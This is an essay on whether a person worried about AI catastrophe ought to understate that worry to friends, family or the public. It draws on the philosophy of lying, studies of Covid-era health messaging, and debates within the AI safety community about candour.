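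The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that the difference between lying and misleading matters less than people think. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), she imagines a man who cooks with peanut oil for a guest with a deadly peanut allergy, hoping to kill her. When the guest asks whether he put any peanuts in the food, he truthfully says no. It would be absurd to give him credit for avoiding a lie. Saul thinks misleading is usually just as bad as lying, except in special settings such as a courtroom, where lawyers are expected to press for a fuller answer. If Saul is right, Ruth gains little morally by switching to "somewhat concerned", even though it is literally true of someone who is terrified.

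### Other answers Ruth could give

| Ruth's answer | What Dan will probably conclude | What she has done |
|---|---|---|
| "Mildly concerned." | She thinks the danger is small | Lied to him or misled him |
| "Can we talk about something else?" | Not much, unless he reads it as a sign that AI doesn't worry her | Kept quiet |
| "I worry about what chatbots do to teenagers." | That is her main worry | Misled him, if she wanted him to think so |
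| "I'd say a 30% chance of catastrophe, but many researchers put it much lower." | She is very worried and might be wrong | Told him what she believes |
| "We're all going to die." | She is certain, or she is being dramatic | Lied, unless he knows she is exaggerating |

Changing the subject is harmless only if Dan doesn't take it as an answer. A shrug from Ruth could reassure him, much as calm faces reassured the students in the smoke-filled room. She can prevent this by telling him that she has strong views and would rather not go into them tonight.

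A nearer worry may be sincere. But Dan asked about AI in general, so he will assume that Ruth has named what worries her most. Adding "among other things" would be enough to warn him against assuming this.

To give Dan an honest figure for the chance of catastrophe, Ruth needs to include a date. If the yearly risk stays constant, a 30% chance within ten years is about 3.5% a year, while 30% within fifty years is only about 0.7% a year. She should also tell him that the number is a judgement, because 30% sounds like a scientific measurement.

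It isn't obvious that people should judge exaggeration much more harshly than understatement, as they tend to do. If Ruth thinks the chance is 30%, she puts the odds at 3 to 7. Leaving Dan with the impression that it is 90%, or 9 to 1, would multiply those odds by 21. Leaving him with the impression that it is 2%, or 1 to 49, would divide them by 21, so by that measure it would distort her view just as much.

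### Reasons for softening

The most sympathetic reason to downplay one's concern is kindness. Dan may have a sick parent or a new baby, and he didn't ask Ruth for upsetting news. Le and Chopik, in *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society*, accept that small lies can help a relationship when the truth would hurt for no purpose, such as when a friend gives you a present you don't like. But they also report that people consistently overestimate how much the truth will hurt. In studies by Emma Levine and Taya Cohen, people who had to be honest found it more pleasant than they had predicted, and it brought them closer to others. Much of this research deals with things like criticism, which the listener can use to improve, so news about extinction could well hurt more.

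Medicine is a closer comparison, since doctors have sometimes hidden terminal illnesses from patients to spare them distress. Le and Chopik found little evidence that hearing the truth harms patients, although the research is limited. They recommend asking patients how much they want to know. A doctor can do this before any test results arrive, but Ruth can't ask Dan whether he wants to hear something grim without revealing that her view is grim. Asking still gives him only a rough idea of what she thinks and lets him decide whether to hear the rest.

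Another reason is that Dan can't do much about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, argues that even people who think disaster is likely should save for retirement, avoid large debts other than a mortgage, and have children if they want them. If Mowshowitz is right, Ruth's 30% would change few of Dan's plans. That makes telling him less useful, but he also loses less if he believes her and she turns out to be wrong. And he could still write to a legislator, or he might prefer to know.

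Ruth might also be wrong about the 30%. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave 5% for a similar question, and Ruth may feel it would be arrogant to frighten Dan with her own estimate. But telling him she is "mildly concerned" conveys neither her estimate nor her doubt about it. If the researchers' views are a good reason to lower her estimate, she should lower it and tell Dan the new one. She could also give him two numbers, for example 30% based on the arguments she finds convincing and 15% once she allows for the people who disagree.

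The asker's own reason for downplaying the concern was that people might listen to a mild worry and dismiss a grave one. None of the experiments on AI messages compared a grave and a mild version of one person's concern, so they don't settle whether that's true. Even if Dan finds the mild version easier to accept, he will only have accepted that AI is a mild concern. Ruth will have to correct that later if she wants him to support anything drastic, and he may then wonder what else she has toned down.

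A reply to the asker recommended softening the delivery instead. The commenter would first ask people about their own work, wait for them to return the question, and then give a short prepared speech that avoided the word "AI" so that nobody thought of science fiction. After that, the speaker should answer questions as honestly as possible. Avoiding words that make people think of killer robots is fair enough. But the commenter's reason for asking about people's work first was that people who have just talked about themselves have their guard down, and a friend who found this out might feel used.

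Bok proposed that before telling a lie, you should look for a truthful alternative. If there is none, you should ask whether you could defend the lie openly to reasonable people, including the kind of people you mean to deceive. Ruth could probably tell Dan a year later that she played down her concern because his father had just died, but it would be harder to tell him she did it because she thought he'd be easier to win over.

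### How much distress do warnings cause?

If Ruth means to be kind, it matters how badly people take such news. Most of the evidence comes from therapists. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), which followed Coxon's resignation, cites a married couple who treat anxiety and said that more of their clients were worried about AI. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quotes a Silicon Valley therapist who said she had never seen "an existential threat like this" in her career. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* ("AI depression" seeps into therapy clinics) reports that about half of those at a workshop for psychologists in Oregon said clients had raised existential worries about AI.

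Therapists mostly see people who are already struggling, so they can't tell us how common such distress is. A survey by Thriveworks, which sells treatment for anxiety, found that about one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety, but the question covered every kind of worry about AI (Boston 25 News, *Survey*). Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, told the Washington Post that most distress about AI has more immediate causes than superintelligence, according to Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026). The most widespread fear was of losing a job.

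The warnings themselves do distress some people. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who thought about AI almost constantly for several days. She had read the latest forecasts of doom and learned that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She has obsessive-compulsive disorder, and compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe. Her therapist helped by reminding her that some things were outside her control.

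If Ruth knew that Dan had a similar condition, she would have a good reason not to bring up extinction. It is less clear that she should reassure him. Clinicians who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder generally advise families against repeated reassurance, because it relieves the anxiety only briefly and the person soon needs more.

Public warnings reach far more vulnerable people than a private conversation does. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts. If one in a thousand became seriously anxious, that would be 100,000 people. Coxon couldn't know who they were or ask how they were feeling the next day, as Ruth can with Dan.

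Downplaying can also be hard on the speaker. A friend who hears "mildly concerned" won't realise that Ruth needs support. A coach who works with people in AI safety has noticed that many feel unable to talk about their work with anyone outside the field. Either they spend twenty minutes explaining the background, or a friend quickly assures them that somebody must have it under control. The asker had made a similar complaint.

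### The listener's interest in knowing

On one of the last normal weekends of early 2020, a writer on LessWrong took an Uber with a friend. As they talked about the coming pandemic and their preparations for it, the friend asked that they speak more discreetly to avoid scaring the driver. The writer found this strange, because both passengers believed a deadly virus was coming and the driver was in as much danger as they were. If anything, they had a responsibility to tell him.

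The writer sees the same instinct in discussions of AI. When Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of human extinction at 10–20%, some people seemed to worry most that the press hadn't explained how he arrived at the number and that the public might become unnecessarily afraid. The writer grants that frightened people may do foolish things, such as buying too much toilet paper or protesting for badly designed policies, but thinks it is much worse if they do nothing about a real danger because nobody told them.

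The driver could act on the information by buying supplies, or by taking fewer passengers until he knew more. Dan has far fewer options with AI, so the story is a better argument for warning people about a virus than about superintelligence. But Dan has a stronger claim than the driver in one respect, because he asked Ruth a direct question, while the driver was only overhearing a conversation.

The essay is also right to be suspicious of arguments that cite the risk of panic. Advisers on risk communication have long complained that officials treat all fear as close to panic, when most of it isn't. They think frightening people is wrong only if it goes beyond what the danger warrants, and that communicators can help people bear the fear. A friend is well placed to help because they can stay for the rest of the evening.

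### The accusation of cowardice

In October 2023, Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an attack on AI safety specialists who hid their real views. The two had met many people who thought AI progress should stop but considered this impossible. These people asked for something more modest and kept quiet about the rest so that officials would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever your intentions.

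A commenter objected that hiding beliefs in this way can be misleading or even dishonest, but most people wouldn't call it a lie. Under the traditional definition, the commenter is right. But if Saul is also right, Leahy and Alfour could drop the word "lying" without weakening their argument much.

The commenter's other objection was stronger. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. That isn't dishonest, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. Likewise, a specialist who would like a worldwide halt can support a modest testing law. But this doesn't justify Ruth's answer to Dan, because he asked what she thinks and she gave him a weaker opinion than the one she holds.

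Leahy and Alfour also argue that concealment hurts other people who want to speak plainly. They had often been told that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them about stopping. They blamed specialists who loudly endorsed responsible scaling policies but were much quieter about wanting to stop. Under these policies, companies keep building more powerful models but promise to add safeguards along the way. Concealment can have a similar effect among friends. If Dan knows three people who are privately terrified of AI and all of them say "mildly concerned", a fourth who admits to being terrified will sound like a crank.

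The essay argues that you should be honest even if you believe honesty makes catastrophe more likely. But its reasons are mostly that honesty works better than people expect, because political manoeuvring has side effects that nobody foresees, junior staff copy their leaders, and plain speakers find allies. These are reasons to doubt that honesty would make catastrophe more likely. Apart from the claim that lying is wrong, the essay offers little to someone who has considered these reasons and still expects honesty to do harm.

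The accusation of lying for personal gain doesn't seem to fit Ruth's case, since she isn't trying to win influence over anybody. But the first reason the asker gave for downplaying was to avoid seeming crazy, which benefits the speaker. Someone who claims to be protecting a friend's feelings may also be protecting their own reputation, and the two motives are easy to confuse.

### What happened when health officials softened the truth

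In late February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks didn't protect ordinary people from the coronavirus, but that health workers needed them. In early April the Centers for Disease Control recommended that everyone wear a cloth face covering in public places where it was hard to keep a distance. By then officials had learned that people without symptoms could spread the virus, so the change was partly an honest correction. But in June Anthony Fauci told the website TheStreet that officials had also been worried about a shortage of masks for health workers. They could have told people from the start that masks might help a little and that nurses needed them more.

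Fauci did something similar with herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an outbreak dies out. Early in the pandemic he tended to say that 60–70% of people would need to be immune, and by December 2020 he was saying 75–85%. He told the New York Times that he had raised the figure partly because of new science and partly because he thought the country was ready to hear it. He had given a lower number when polls suggested that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. As more people became willing, he decided he could "nudge this up a bit". He thought the true figure was somewhere between 70% and 90%.

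Most of the numbers he gave fell within the range he believed, so he could say he hadn't lied. But listeners assumed he had chosen them based on the evidence, when he had chosen them partly by guessing what people could bear to hear. Ruth does the same if she picks "mildly" because she thinks Dan can't take more.

It is hard to say how much these episodes reduced trust in American health officials, because that trust fell for many reasons. Experiments can better isolate the effect of candour. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague information about a vaccine or clear information about its good or bad features. Being open about the bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't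 make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

So the officials who were tempted to be vague would have gained nothing by it. Openness did have a drawback, but Michael Bang Petersen, the study's lead author, argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that when people hesitate because of a known side effect, officials can discuss it with them. People who hesitate because they suspect a cover-up are much harder to answer.

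Other experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty does little harm at first and helps preserve trust later. Stedtnitz and colleagues told some of their 2,165 participants how uncertain the figures for a hypothetical Covid vaccine were, which didn't reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. When the results turned out worse than expected, but within the stated range, people who had been told the range lost less confidence. In a separate trial, people heard a government representative describe a vaccine's effectiveness, then received conflicting information. Those who had heard a confident announcement lost more trust, by about a third of a standard deviation, than those who had heard an uncertain one.

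Balance doesn't seem to make a message look weak either. In a British trial described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people found an even-handed summary of the evidence on a vaccine as trustworthy as one written to persuade. Those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine trusted the even-handed one slightly more.

Surveys give a rougher idea of the damage done when officials aren't open. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those people felt that important information was missing. People who already dislike a vaccine may be quick to blame the officials promoting it, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

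The comparison with AI isn't exact. The officials in these studies wanted people to accept something, and the awkward facts were reasons to refuse it. For someone warning about AI, the awkward facts are that many experts disagree, that nobody knows the date, and that a pause might delay new medicines. The vaccine studies suggest that Ruth would keep Dan's trust by admitting these things, though she might persuade him less that evening. They don't directly test whether she could persuade him by understating the danger. The mask advice is a little closer, since officials weren't fully truthful in order to get the behaviour they wanted, and the public found out within months.

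### Who is asking

Ruth doesn't owe a stranger on a train her views, and she can read her book instead. But if she does answer, the stranger won't know that she tends to understate things, and she won't be able to correct the impression later. "More worried than most people" takes no longer to say than "mildly concerned", and it is true. The stranger can then ask more or let it drop.

A parent is different because the relationship is long and much of a parent's distress may be about Ruth. Her mother may care less about the probability of catastrophe than about whether Ruth is sleeping and whether she still wants children. Ruth can answer those questions truthfully without going through the arguments that AI could cause extinction. If Ruth hides her concern, her mother will probably find out eventually and know that Ruth kept it from her.

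How much to tell someone also depends on what they would want. Mowshowitz considers a dying grandmother who asks whether there is a heaven. He wouldn't lie to her, but thinks it would be cruel to raise the subject if she hadn't asked and it wasn't affecting her. If Ruth's grandmother were dying, there would be even less reason for Ruth to bring up AI, because her grandmother couldn't act on the news and wouldn't live to see the outcome.

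People evidently accept some deception of children, since most parents let young ones believe in Santa Claus, but that belief is pleasant and ends harmlessly. A child who asks whether robots will kill everyone is usually frightened already, and will eventually find out what the adults thought. Mowshowitz says he wouldn't hide the danger from his children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war, but he sees no point in telling them that they may not get to grow up. For a seven-year-old, it might be enough to say that some people worry about this, that Ruth is one of them, and that adults are working on it. A seventeen-year-old who is choosing a degree can make better use of a full answer, including the views of experts who disagree.

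Specialists have the least excuse for downplaying their concern, because people treat their opinions as evidence. If Ruth were an accountant, Dan would take "mildly concerned" as a description of how she felt, but if she tested AI models for a living, he would reasonably take it to mean that the tests were going well. A legislator or journalist might draw the same conclusion and act on it.

Some specialists apparently do soften their views in public. When he resigned, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but privately expressed fear to him, according to The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*. This is one man's account, and he had just left in protest, but Leahy and Alfour had said much the same three years earlier. Insiders can also speak candidly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher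 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet.

For the same reason, a specialist who exaggerates does more harm than an accountant who exaggerates. Specialists may also have to keep some information confidential, which can justify withholding a test result but not pretending to be calm about it. Some avoid giving a number because newspapers will print it without the caveats, as happened to Hinton. They can instead explain in words how worried they are and why they don't trust any single figure.
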